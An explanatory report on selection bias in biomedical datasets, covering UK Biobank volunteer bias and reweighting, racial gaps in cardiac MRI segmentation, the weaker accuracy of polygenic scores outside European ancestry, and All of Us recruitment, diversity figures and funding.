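There is little evidence of uptake, and most of it is indirect. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* compared existing formats for describing datasets with the STANDING Together list, and no single format covered all of it. A search of papers and the code-sharing site GitHub then found 260 completed descriptions of 254 datasets of any kind. Of these descriptions, 176 used Datasheets, a general-purpose questionnaire, and only two used Healthsheets, the version adapted for health data.

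## UK Biobank and genetic risk scores that weaken outside European ancestry

UK Biobank, a cohort of about 500,000 British volunteers, has far more detailed records of its members than the skin archives have of their patients. Its staff collected questionnaires, body measurements and biological samples from each person, analysed their DNA, and scanned large subsets of the group. They also follow everyone's health through national records. Researchers can therefore work out quite precisely how the volunteers differ from people who did not take part. These differences matter widely because more than 38,000 researchers have registered to use the data and have published over 10,000 papers from it, according to *Health-related quality of life in the UK Biobank Experience of Pain follow-up*.

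### Recruiting by post

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank wrote to 9,238,453 people on the National Health Service's registers. All were aged 40 to 69 and lived within about 25 miles of one of 22 assessment centres in England, Wales and Scotland. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that 503,317 of them (5.45%) agreed to join and came to a centre.

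The organisers had permission to keep a few details about the people who did not join, so Fry and colleagues could compare response rates. About 9% of invited people aged 60 or over took part, compared with 3% of those aged 40 to 44. The rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. It was 9.6% in South West England, 4.7% in London and 4.3% in the west of Scotland.

The volunteers were also healthier than other people of their age. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% smoked, compared with 22% in a national survey, and 4.6% reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.9%. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate was 46.2% below the national rate for men and 55.5% below it for women. Cancer was less common overall, but prostate cancer was more common among the volunteers at every age.

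People from ethnic minorities are underrepresented in UK Biobank. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, limited the 2011 census to the ages and areas that had received invitation letters. White people made up 88.8% of that population but 94.6% of participants, so people from other ethnic groups joined at roughly half the rate their numbers would suggest. The cohort is closer to Great Britain as a whole, where white people made up 94.5% of the same age group in the 2001 census and 91.3% in the 2011 census, but this is a weaker comparison because most of the assessment centres were in cities. The cohort has 8,066 Black participants, 1,837 Pakistani participants and 236 Bangladeshi participants. The Bangladeshi share is about a seventh of the share in the 2011 census.

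### Reweighting the volunteers

Fry and colleagues accepted that UK Biobank cannot show how common a disease is in Britain. They argued that it can still show how a cause relates to a disease, because smoking, for example, should damage the lungs of volunteers and non-volunteers alike. Van Alten and colleagues tested a version of this claim.

The researchers used a 5% sample of the 2011 census, which had a response rate of 95%, and kept the 687,491 people who matched the invited population. They then built a statistical model to predict who had joined UK Biobank from traits recorded in both sources, such as age, sex, ethnicity, education, work, housing and self-reported health. Each participant received an inverse probability weight, which is larger for people from groups that rarely joined. If 3% of one group joined and 9% of another, each participant from the first group counts three times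 as much.

| | Invited population (census) | UK Biobank | UK Biobank, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Own their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| University degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |

Relationships between traits were also wrong in UK Biobank. In the census, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work, but in UK Biobank the difference was about 30 points. People born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to be in poor health in the census, but slightly less likely in UK Biobank.

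A made-up example shows how volunteering can do this. Suppose 10% of older people and 5% of younger people are ill. Of those invited, 3% of ill people of any age join, along with 10% of healthy older people and 4% of healthy younger people. Of 1,000 older people invited, 3 ill and 90 healthy people join, so 3.2% of the older volunteers are ill. Of 1,000 younger people invited, on average 1.5 ill and 38 healthy people join, so 3.8% of the younger volunteers are ill. Older age therefore appears to protect against illness, even though every record is correct.

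Weighting removed 87% of the bias on average across these comparisons. That figure is optimistic because the weights were built from the same traits used in the comparisons. When van Alten and colleagues left both traits of a comparison out of the weighting model, the weights still removed about 69% of the bias, which is a better guide to how well they would work for traits the census does not cover.

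Fry's argument held up better for causes of death. Weighting changed most links between lifestyle and mortality only a little. Exercise was the exception, though a researcher could not have known in advance which links would change. Before weighting, people who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of those who did more than seven and a half hours a week. After weighting, they died at 2.03 times the rate.

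Weighting also makes the cohort less informative, equivalent to a representative sample 32% of its size, or about 157,000 people. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* describes another set of weights, based on a national health survey, that ranged from 0.02 to about 50, so one volunteer could count 2,500 times as much as another. Weights also cannot replace missing people. If the 236 Bangladeshi participants count for seven times as much, the cohort still holds information on only 236 people.

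### Heart scans

Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (*Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis*, 2021) tested how this shortage affects an image model. They used MRI scans of 5,903 UK Biobank participants, about 80% of them white, a more mixed group than the whole cohort. Ten experts, who did not know the participants' race or sex, had traced the heart's two main chambers and the muscle wall of the left one. Doctors use such outlines to calculate how well the heart pumps.

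The team trained a standard network, nnU-Net, on 4,723 people to draw the outlines, and tested it on 590 others. They scored it by the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (area inside both outlines) / (area inside the model's outline + area inside the expert's outline)

A score of 100% means the outlines are identical. The data included similar numbers of men and women, and the network scored 87.0% for men and 87.1% for women. It scored 93.5% for white participants and between 84.5% and 88.9% for other racial groups.

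The team then tried three remedies. The first balanced each small batch of training scans, with equal numbers from every racial group. The second trained another network alongside the first to recognise the person's race. The third trained one model on everybody and then continued training a separate copy for each group. For comparison, the team also trained a model on a small balanced set, with 87 people from each group. The table gives Dice scores. In the rows below the first, the figures for white participants are calculated from the averages in the paper.

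| Dice score (%) | White | Asian | Black | Chinese | Mixed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.5 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Equal batches | 90.9 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 93.5 |
| Added race classifier | 92.8 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.3 |
| Separate model per group | 91.1 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| Small balanced set | 79.3 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 80.7 |

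Puyol-Antón and colleagues rated the separate models the fairest remedy, but using them requires knowing each patient's race. Equal batches require that information only during training. Both methods lowered the score for white participants by more than two points and left them the worst-served group, though the gap was much smaller than the original one.

Training on the small balanced set gave nearly equal results across groups, but worse results for all of them. So the scans of white participants also helped the other groups, provided those groups' own scans carried enough weight in training. This is more encouraging than the chest X-ray experiments, where balancing helped only sometimes. The evidence is thin, though, because the smallest groups had only about ten people in the test set and the paper gives two figures for Chinese participants under ordinary training, 83.8% and 87.6% (the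 table uses the second, which agrees with the paper's averages).

### How a polygenic risk score works

UK Biobank is also a major source of polygenic risk scores, which add up many small genetic effects to estimate a person's risk of a disease. Building a score starts with a genome-wide association study, in which researchers compare the DNA of a large group of people at the places where people differ, called variants. At each place, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular version. The researchers test each variant separately to see whether people with more copies tend to have, for example, higher cholesterol. The slope of that relationship is the variant's effect size.

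They next decide which variants to keep and how much to trust each estimate, since many of the effects are tiny and some are due to chance. The score is then a weighted sum:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies the person carries and β is the adjusted effect size. Suppose a score uses three variants with weights of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.08. A person with two copies of the first and one each of the others scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.17. Real scores often use thousands of variants or more. A score means little without other people's scores to compare it with.

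Most variants in a score do not cause the disease. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together, a pattern geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. If a harmless variant usually accompanies a harmful one, it will also be more common in people with the disease, and the study may pick it out instead. This matters little within the population that supplied the data, because there the harmless variant is a good stand-in for the harmful one.

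### Why the score loses accuracy

Genetic ancestry is an estimate, based on DNA, of where a person's ancestors lived, and it is distinct from race and ethnicity. A variant that stands in for a nearby causal variant in one population may do so poorly in another, because the stretches of DNA that people inherit together differ between populations. For example, the correlation between the two variants might be 0.9 in Europeans and 0.3 in another population. The stand-in would then capture 0.9², or 81%, of the variation that the causal variant explains in Europeans, but only 0.3², or 9%, in the other population, even if the causal variant had the same effect in both.

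Variants also differ in frequency between populations. A variant with frequency p and effect β adds 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance of a trait. That is 0.42β² at a frequency of 30% and 0.04β², about a tenth as much, at 2%. A study of Europeans mostly finds variants that are common in Europeans, and these explain less of the variance in populations where they are rare. It will also miss variants that are common elsewhere but almost absent in Europe, however many Europeans it recruits.

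Diet, medical care and other environmental factors also differ between populations and may change what a variant does. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, estimated that for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes, differences in linkage and variant frequency explain 70% to 80% of the accuracy that European-based scores lose in people of African ancestry.

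A variant known as Duffy-null, common in people of African ancestry, is strongly associated with lower counts of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. It is so rare in white British people that scores trained on them leave it out. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) applied such a score to patients in Los Angeles. Patients genetically further from the British training group tended to have lower neutrophil counts, but the score tended to predict higher ones.

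### From ancestry groups to genetic distance

Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019) published the best-known estimates of this loss of accuracy in *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities*. They built scores from European data for 17 traits, such as height and blood measurements, and checked how much of the variation between people each score explained. In the journal version, accuracy was lower than in people of European ancestry by a factor of 1.6 in Hispanic and South Asian people, 2.0 in East Asian people and 4.5 in people of African ancestry. An earlier manuscript gave 2.5 for East Asian people and 4.9 for people of African ancestry, and other articles, including *Ancestry, race and ethnicity*, still quote those figures.

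Genetic studies of the same size in Britain and Japan produced scores that generally worked better in the population that supplied the data. The shortfall outside European ancestry therefore comes largely from who was in the studies, not from European DNA being easier to predict from. Both sets of scores did badly in people of African ancestry.

At the time, about 79% of participants in genome-wide studies were of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population. Among later counts, *Optimal strategies for learning multi-ancestry polygenic scores vary across traits* cites about 86%, and *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* gives 95.2% as of February 2023, the most recent dated figure. The counts may use different methods, so the share may not have risen by that much. Such counts can also include the same cohort many times if many studies reuse it, so UK Biobank itself pushes the European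 share up.

Averages by ancestry group hide a lot of variation within each group. Ding and colleagues trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British participants in UK Biobank and estimated their accuracy separately for each of 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. To measure each patient's genetic distance from the training group, they identified the 20 main lines of variation (principal components) in the training group's DNA, placed each patient on the same lines, and took the straight-line distance from the patient to the centre of the training group.

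Accuracy fell steadily as distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.95 across the 84 traits (−1 would be a perfect straight-line decline). Even among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. For height, accuracy was the same for the closest tenth of Hispanic patients as for the most distant tenth of Europeans. The method also gave estimates for the 6% of patients who did not fit any standard ancestry group, whom group-based studies leave out.

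These estimates come from a model that assumes a variant has the same effect in everyone. Ding and colleagues call them an upper limit, and the estimate for neutrophils in African Americans was too high because the model did not account for Duffy-null. But when they checked the height scores against patients' measured heights, the decline was almost as regular, with a correlation of −0.92. In a simulation, they also trained scores on 5,000 UK Biobank participants of Nigerian and Caribbean ancestry, and accuracy again fell with distance from that group.

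### New variants in the All of Us genomes

Broader data should help with both of the main causes, by revealing variants that European studies cannot detect and by showing which stand-in variants remain reliable across populations. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024) describes 245,388 genomes, 51.1% of them from people of mostly non-European ancestry. The team found more than a billion variants, over 275 million of which were missing from the standard public catalogue. About 3.9 million of these change a protein.

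Nearly all of these protein-changing variants are rare. Only 883 had a frequency above 1%, and 454 were common in at least one non-European group but rare in Europeans. Rare variants matter for diagnosing inherited diseases caused by a single gene, but they do little for polygenic scores, which draw mostly on common variants. The scores benefit more from better estimates of already known variants.

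The team also checked whether known links between variants and diseases appeared in the new data. Among the links that the data were large enough to test, 1,064 of 1,421 (74.9%) held up in people of European ancestry and 18 of 25 (72.0%) in people of African ancestry. These similar rates are good evidence that the health records are usable. But the European test covered 57 times as many links, partly because earlier studies had found so few in African populations.

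Harmful variants were reported in 2.1% of people of European ancestry, about twice the rate in people of East Asian ancestry. Part of that difference may arise because reference databases hold less information on understudied groups, so patients from these groups may carry harmful variants that no laboratory yet recognises.

### How much accuracy broader data regained

*All of Us diversity and scale improve polygenic prediction contextually* describes polygenic scores for 32 traits and diseases that researchers trained on All of Us, UK Biobank or both, with up to about 750,000 people. They tested the scores on All of Us participants held out of training. Accuracy improved for some participants across several traits, most of all for underrepresented groups. It still fell with genetic distance, but less steeply than for scores trained only on Europeans.

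Combining All of Us with UK Biobank did not always produce the best score. For neutrophil counts in people of African ancestry, the score trained on All of Us alone explained 5.5% of the variation, while the score trained on both explained 3.5%. The half million people in UK Biobank, nearly all of them white, diluted the signal from the Duffy region. The advantage of using All of Us alone depended on a single variant with a large effect, so this result is little evidence about traits that thousands of variants influence.

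*Polygenic prediction of body mass index and obesity through the life course* (2025) used genetic data from up to 5.1 million people, 71.1% of European ancestry and 4.6% of African ancestry, to predict body mass index with a polygenic score. The score explained 17.6% of the variation in body mass index among Europeans in UK Biobank and 16% among East Asian Americans, but less than 3% in the population where it performed worst.

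*Multi-ancestry polygenic risk scores for the prediction of type 2 diabetes* (2025) pooled studies of 360,000 people with type 2 diabetes and 1.8 million without, 41% of them non-European. The resulting scores outperformed earlier ones in all five ancestry groups, according to Mass General Research Institute's *Researchers Develop Genetic Risk Scores for Type 2 Diabetes*, and people at the highest genetic risk were three to seven times as likely to develop the disease. This improvement does not mean that the new scores are equally accurate in every group.

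Data from Africa are still much scarcer, and a single "African" group is too broad for genetic prediction. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* drew on 110,000 people of African ancestry and tested the resulting scores in Malawi. A score from southern African data explained 0.11% of the variation in kidney function, too little to usefully predict any one person's kidney function. Scores from eastern African data, western African data or all ancestries together explained even less, and the amounts were indistinguishable from zero. The southern African participants were genetically closest to the Malawians, which fits the pattern of accuracy declining with genetic distance.

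### Using the scores in clinics

American hospitals have started to give patients polygenic scores. Lennon, Kottyan and colleagues (2024), in *Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores*, describe how eMERGE, a network of hospital research groups, prepared scores for a study of 25,000 children and adults. The network began with 23 conditions and kept ten. It dropped glaucoma, rheumatoid arthritis and Crohn's disease early on, partly because it had too few diverse datasets to check the scores. The data gap therefore affected which scores patients of every ancestry could receive.

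The network also had to deal with scores whose average and spread differ between ancestries for reasons that may have nothing to do with disease. Suppose a score averages 0 in one group and 1 in another, each with a standard deviation of 1, and doctors label anyone above 2 as high-risk. They will label about 2% of the first group and 16% of the second. Lennon and colleagues used genetic data from 13,475 All of Us participants to model how the average and spread of each score change with ancestry, and then adjusted each patient's result:

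adjusted score = (raw score − expected average for the person's ancestry) / expected standard deviation

After this adjustment, similar shares of people of every ancestry receive a high-risk result. The adjustment needs a diverse reference group, so UK Biobank, whose participants are so uniform in ancestry, would have been a poor choice. But the adjustment adds no information about disease. If a score barely predicts heart disease in people of African ancestry, the right number of them will get a high-risk result, but many will be the wrong people. Lennon and colleagues counted a score as validated once it had a statistically significant link to the disease in at least two of four broad ancestry groups, so a patient from one of the other groups could receive a result from a score that had not been shown to work in that group.

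## All of Us: how it recruits and who has joined

The eMERGE hospitals could use All of Us as a reference group because its organisers set out to recruit the kinds of people earlier studies had missed. The US Congress created the programme in 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, a broad law on medical research, and NIH runs it. *Diversity and inclusion for the All of Us research program* (Mapes, Foster and colleagues, 2020) quotes the act's instruction to "ensure inclusion of a broad range of participants". The programme began recruiting in 2017, launched officially in 2018 and aims to enrol at least a million people.

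### Two ways to join

All of Us pays some health systems to recruit participants. People who live near one of these enrol through it, and it sends in their electronic health records. Everyone else signs up online as a "direct volunteer" and can pass on their own records. Tang, Samarakoon and colleagues describe both routes in *2025Q4R6 v9 Data Characterization Report*, the official account of the latest data. After giving consent, participants must complete a survey called The Basics, which asks about race, ethnicity, sex, age, schooling, income and work. Everything else is optional, including further surveys, height and weight measurements, samples for DNA analysis, and sharing health records or data from a Fitbit activity tracker.

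In data up to 2022, Borza and colleagues could link 269,862 participants to one of 50 health systems. Seven of the 50 recruited mainly around Chicago and three around New York, but others covered places such as Selma, Alabama, and Wausau, Wisconsin.

Anyone can volunteer for All of Us, so unlike UK Biobank it has no list of everyone it invited, and nobody can calculate a response rate for the whole programme. Borza and colleagues cite a study at one recruiting site in which people from underrepresented groups were more likely than others to join when staff approached them, the reverse of the pattern in UK Biobank. This is only one site, but it suggests that some of the shortfall of these groups in other studies comes from how recruiters invite people.

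Mapes and colleagues reached a similar view from earlier research. Rural Americans were about as willing as people in cities to take part in studies, but had less access to them. Distrust of researchers was also a major barrier, particularly for Black Americans. All of Us has tried to deal with both problems by recruiting through community organisations as well as academic hospitals. Participant representatives also helped to check the wording of the survey questions. The programme's community enrolment partners were among those who signed a June 2026 letter to Congress, Friends of All of Us Research Program's *Dedicated FY 2027 funding for the All of Us Research Program* (2026). The signatories include the National Alliance for Hispanic Health, the Asian Health Coalition and the John Henry Institute for Black Men's Health and Policy Innovation.

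At first, only people who already owned a Fitbit could share its data. The programme then gave free Fitbits to people from underrepresented groups. When enrolment in this scheme closed in December 2024, 45,460 people had agreed to take part, and about three quarters of them supplied Fitbit data.

Participants can also receive results from their DNA. NIH (2026) reports that the programme has sent more than 733,000 health-related results to over 277,000 people. Denny (2026), the programme's chief executive, writes in *Advancing Cross-NIH Science Through Shared Genomic and Real-World Data Infrastructure* that by May 2026 more than 5,490 of them had learned of a potentially life-threatening variant in one of 59 genes. One was a man in his sixties with no relevant family history, whose doctors then found and removed an early thyroid cancer. Another 145,000 or more received results that could affect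 their choice of medicines. The offer of results gives people a reason to join, though it may appeal most to those who already take an interest in their health.

### Access without downloads

Researchers analyse the data on a cloud platform, the Researcher Workbench, which opened in May 2020. Access is free, but their institution must first sign an agreement with the programme, and they must register and complete training. Denny says a newcomer can start work within two hours, while other large cohorts take nine to twelve months to grant access. Users cannot download the raw data, which prevents the problem with the chest X-ray collections, where copies without patient details spread across other websites. The programme also monitors what users do and publishes a description of each project.

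The data come in two tiers. The Registered Tier holds surveys, physical measurements, health records and Fitbit data, with dates in the health records shifted to protect privacy. The Controlled Tier adds the genomes and more detailed information about participants. According to a guide from SC CTSI, a clinical research institute in Southern California, the Registered Tier merges the less common races into one category, all sexual orientations other than straight into another, and all gender identities other than man or woman into a third. This makes participants harder to identify, but a researcher who wants to study Hmong or Filipino participants, for example, has to apply for the Controlled Tier.

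### The June 2026 release

The latest release covers 747,028 people who enrolled by 1 January 2025, up from 633,547 in the previous one. It includes more than 535,000 whole genomes and nearly 482,000 health records. NIH calls it the world's largest database to combine the two.

Tang and colleagues report that 56.0% of participants described themselves as white and 78.8% as not Hispanic or Latino. Women make up 62.6%, and about one participant in five is in their sixties. 22.6% hold a degree beyond a bachelor's, a much higher share than among American adults overall. Like UK Biobank, All of Us has attracted a well-educated group, but a far more racially mixed one. Among participants with genomes in the release, 52.4% are white, 16.5% Black and 3.4% Asian. Tang and colleagues urge caution in applying findings from the cohort to the whole US population.

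### What the 86% figure counts

NIH says that more than 645,000 participants, or 86% of the total, come from communities "historically underrepresented in biomedical research". The programme calls them underrepresented in biomedical research (UBR), and a person needs only one qualifying trait to be counted. The table follows the programme's official list, *How does All of Us assess diversity?*, as of September 2025.

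| Trait | Who counts as underrepresented |
|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | Anyone who selects a race other than white, more than one race, or an ethnicity not listed under white |
| Age | People aged 65 or over when they join |
| Income | Households at or below twice the federal poverty level |
| Education | People without a high school diploma or equivalent |
| Place | Residents of rural and non-metropolitan areas |
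| Disability | People with a condition that substantially limits a major activity of daily life |
| Access to care | People with no health insurance, no source of primary care, or recent trouble getting the care they needed |
| Sex, gender and sexual orientation | People who are intersex, not straight, or neither a man nor a woman by their own description |

A 66-year-old retired white surgeon living in central Boston and a 30-year-old Black woman without health insurance therefore both count as underrepresented, and they count equally toward the 86% figure, although earlier studies are much more likely to have missed the woman.

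Most Americans also count as underrepresented in biomedical research (UBR). Borza and colleagues calculated that 54.6% of a cohort matching the US Census would be UBR on age, race and ethnicity alone. Suppose, with invented rates, that among everyone else 20% had a low income, 20% a disability, 15% a rural address and 25% trouble getting care, and that these traits were unrelated. The share with none of the four would be 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75, or about 41%, so 59% would have at least one. The UBR share of the whole cohort would then be 54.6% + (0.59 × 45.4%), or about 81%. In reality the traits overlap, which would lower the total, but a UBR share of 86% can still be much less impressive than it sounds.

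Age also accounts for a large share of the participants counted as underrepresented in biomedical research (UBR). By age, race and ethnicity alone, 66.6% of the participants in Borza's analysis were UBR, and 43.6% belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. The other 23 percentage points, about a third of the UBR total, were white, non-Hispanic people aged 65 or over.

The evidence that every group on the list was underrepresented is uneven. Mapes and colleagues, who set out the original definition, screened about 645 articles and compared 15 large cohort studies, all but one of them American. Thirteen of the 15 had no usable data on household income, only one reported on disability, and none reported sexual orientation or gender identity. They acknowledged that, outside race, ethnicity and sex, most studies had not published the figures needed to tell whether a group was missing. Five of the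 studies included older adults, who made up from less than 17% to 37% of participants. People aged 65 or over are 23% of American adults aged 20 and over, so some cohorts already represented them well. Mapes and colleagues noted that people over 75 may be scarcer.

NIH's announcement of the June 2026 release describes the groups differently, giving as examples older adults, women, people with disabilities, residents of rural areas and "people of all races and ethnicities", which taken literally would include everybody. Mapes and colleagues explicitly excluded women from the original definition because women already made up more than half of the participants in NIH-funded research. Women are not on the official list either, and Tang and colleagues refer readers to that list for the definition used with the new data.

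Borza's data also suggest that the 86% leaves women out. There, 33.4% of participants were white, non-Hispanic and under 65. If about three fifths of them were women, as in the cohort generally, counting women would raise the UBR share from 66.6% to about 87%. Adding people who qualify by low income, disability or rural residence would bring it well over 90%. This is a rough check because the cohort has changed since 2022, but the most likely explanation is that the press office described the count loosely.

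The programme has two recruitment targets: 75% of participants from UBR groups and 45% from racial and ethnic minorities. The second is much more informative because fewer people qualify. A cohort matching the Census would be 37.3% minority, so reaching 45% requires deliberate recruitment. It is hard to tell from the headline figures whether the June 2026 release meets this target, because the 44% who did not report being white include people who skipped the question, and some who reported being white may be Hispanic.

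### How the cohort compares with the Census

Borza and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using data on people who joined between 2017 and 2022. They started with 413,448 participants and removed almost 90,000, many of them Hispanic, whose answers were missing or did not match a Census category. Nearly 85% of Hispanic participants had given an answer on race that had no Census equivalent, which is common when a form asks about race and ethnicity separately. The Census Bureau assigns a race to people in this position, so the team did the same, drawing at random from the races reported by other Hispanic participants of the same age group and gender. This returned almost 64,000 people to the analysis, but it means the race figures are partly estimates.

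The table covers the 269,862 people linked to a recruiting health system. Their make-up was similar to that of the whole cohort. The Census figures are for people aged 20 and over.

| | All of Us | US Census |
|---|---|---|
| Age 20–44 | 30.0% | 44.3% |
| Age 45–64 | 36.5% | 32.7% |
| Age 65 and over | 33.5% | 23.0% |
| Women | 61.5% | 50.9% |
| Men | 38.5% | 49.1% |
| White | 68.7% | 77.9% |
| Black | 23.8% | 13.2% |
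| Asian | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Two or more races | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Hispanic or Latino (any race) | 19.7% | 16.7% |

The programme has most clearly succeeded in recruiting Black participants, whose share of the cohort is nearly twice their share of the population. Racial and ethnic minorities made up 43.6% of the whole cohort and 45.2% of the group linked to a health system, just above the target. Asian people, men and younger adults are underrepresented. Asian participants' share of the cohort is less than three fifths of their Census share, a gap that isn't visible in the overall figure for minorities because the large number of Black participants offsets it.

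The team then combined age, gender, race and ethnicity into 60 groups, such as Hispanic Asian women aged 20 to 44. For each group they calculated two benchmarks, its share of the population and an equal share of one sixtieth, or 1.7%. In a cohort that balances representation and coverage, each group's share should fall between the two. This was true of 35 of the 60 groups in All of Us. The groups that fell short were mostly non-Hispanic Asian and Pacific Islander, and these consistently had fewer men than women.

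### A change of direction after the pandemic

In the first seven months of recruitment, to January 2018, the cohort's makeup moved closer to that of the Census population and became more evenly spread across groups. For the next two years the programme kept enrolling Black and Hispanic people at well above their population shares, which improved coverage but made the cohort less like the Census population.

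Recruitment slowed sharply when the pandemic began in March 2020 and picked up again from April 2021. By then the trend had reversed. The Black share of the cohort fell from 26.4% in 2020 to 23.8% by the end of the data in 2022, and the Hispanic share fell from 20.4% to 19.7%. The cohort's makeup moved closer to the Census again, but its coverage worsened.

These percentages cover everyone recruited so far, so the change among new recruits must have been larger. If the cohort had grown by half after the peak, for example, only about 19% of the new recruits would have been Black. Borza and colleagues did not establish the cause. The programme may have changed its strategy, some sites may have reopened sooner than others, or different people may have been willing to come in.

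The Asian share of participants followed a different pattern, falling for most of the period from late 2017 onwards. One reason is that health systems with few Asian recruits supplied a growing proportion of participants.

### Moving recruiters between sites

Sites in the same city can recruit quite different people. Of the three health systems in New York, only one enrolled Asian people at or above their share of the population, and only one enrolled any Pacific Islanders. Borza and colleagues therefore asked whether All of Us could have built a better-balanced cohort of the same size from the same 50 health systems by assigning more recruiters to some and fewer to others.

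If 2% of the people who join at one site are Asian and 12% at another, moving enough staff to recruit 1,000 people at the second site instead of the first adds about 100 Asian participants without making the cohort any larger. This is hard to plan because the planner has to weigh all 60 groups and 50 sites at once, and doesn't know at the start who will join where.

The simulation began in 2017 with no information about any site. In each of 21 rounds, one for every three months, a program estimated the mix of people each site would bring in and divided recruitment effort among the sites to bring the cohort as close as possible to a target balance of representation and coverage. It then drew simulated recruits from the real mix of people who had joined at each site up to that date and updated its estimates. The team ensured that no site received more than about 148 times the effort of any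 other, and ran the whole simulation 40 times.

| | Actual cohort | Simulated cohort (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the Census (0 is a perfect match) | 0.183 | 0.151 |
| Distance from equal groups (0 is perfectly equal) | 1.045 | 0.956 |
| Groups between the two benchmarks | 35 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Racial and ethnic minorities | 45.2% | 46.7% |
| All UBR groups, by age, race and ethnicity | 69.4% | 68.2% |

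The simulated cohort did better on both distances in all 40 runs, with the largest gains for Asian, Pacific Islander and multiracial people. However, its overall UBR share, the measure NIH uses in its announcements, was slightly lower.

Much of the reallocation took place between similar sites. Two Boston health systems draw on much the same neighbourhoods, but the program sent more recruiters to one and fewer to the other because the first enrolled relatively more Black people. It also cut back the Pittsburgh site, which had supplied the second-highest number of participants but relatively few from groups underrepresented in biomedical research (UBR).

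The improvements are modest, about 18% on the first distance and 9% on the second, and probably optimistic. Sites in New Orleans, Milwaukee and Chicago would have had to recruit around ten times as many people as they did, and the extra recruits might not have resembled the earlier ones. Real health systems also can't hire and move staff every three months. When the team allowed changes only once a year, the gains shrank but did not disappear. Even in the simulation, the cohort stayed well short of the target balance because few of the 50 sites enrol many Asian people. Fixing that shortage would probably require new sites, which the same method could help to choose.

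### American Indian and Alaska Native participants

The data that Borza and colleagues used included nobody who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. People from these groups had joined All of Us, but NIH withheld their data while it consulted tribal governments about the programme. Individual consent isn't enough for a tribe, because a study of its members can affect the whole community, including those who never took part.

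The June 2026 release includes 31,798 people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or together with another group. They make up 4.3% of participants. Their data are about as complete as everyone else's. Of this group, 63.3% have health records, compared with about 65% of all participants, and 69.5% have some genetic data. A total of 17,021 have survey answers, physical measurements, health records and genetic data. MIMIC-IV has only a few hundred American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

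The programme does not ask for proof of tribal enrolment or descent. The group may therefore include people with little connection to any tribe, and researchers cannot treat results from it as describing a particular tribe.

### The 2025 order on gender identity

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that recognises only two sexes and tells federal agencies to remove material that promotes "gender ideology". The Transmitter's *U.S. human data repositories 'under review' for gender identity descriptors* reports that NIH staff emailed scientists in March 2025 to say that their data archives had to comply. At least 34 archives then posted a notice that they were under review. All of Us is not among the archives the article names. According to the Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026), about 360 federal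 data collections had dropped at least one question on sexual orientation or gender identity by January 2026, and most of the deleted questions concerned gender identity.

There is no evidence that All of Us removed its data on gender identity and sexual orientation. Tang and colleagues' account of the June 2026 release still lists both as things participants can report in The Basics, and the official UBR list still included sexual and gender minorities in September 2025. The Registered Tier merges the smaller gender and sexual orientation categories, but it also merges the smaller racial categories, which suggests the reason is privacy.

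The release cannot show whether the survey has changed, because everyone in it enrolled by 1 January 2025, almost three weeks before the order. The next release will be the first to include people who joined afterwards. NIH's June 2026 announcement about the programme leaves sexual and gender minorities out of its examples of underrepresented groups, but it also leaves out people on low incomes, so the omission is only weak evidence that the order influenced how NIH talks about the programme.

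### Less money for recruitment

All of Us received $541 million in fiscal 2023, and its budget had fallen by 72% by fiscal 2026, according to Friends of All of Us Research Program, which implies a 2026 budget of about $151 million. The coalition was asking Congress for more money and includes institutions that work on the programme, but NIH's own figures are similar.

The money came from yearly appropriations to the NIH director's office and a fund that the Cures Act set up for fiscal years 2017 to 2026. That fund shrank over time and has now ended. In fiscal 2026 it supplied $31 million to the Precision Medicine Initiative, the wider effort that gave rise to All of Us, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The All of Us Research Program's *Funding and Research Partnerships* projects $122 million for fiscal 2027, nearly 80% below the 2023 level. The administration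 had proposed $113.8 million, which the coalition says would cover little more than keeping the existing data and samples safe.

Other parts of NIH and two other federal agencies contributed about $106 million in fiscal 2026. If the budget figures exclude this money, total support that year was about $257 million, a little under half the 2023 budget. These contributions pay for particular studies, such as one on nutrition and one on retinal images, and the programme says they don't fully or permanently replace the funding it has lost.

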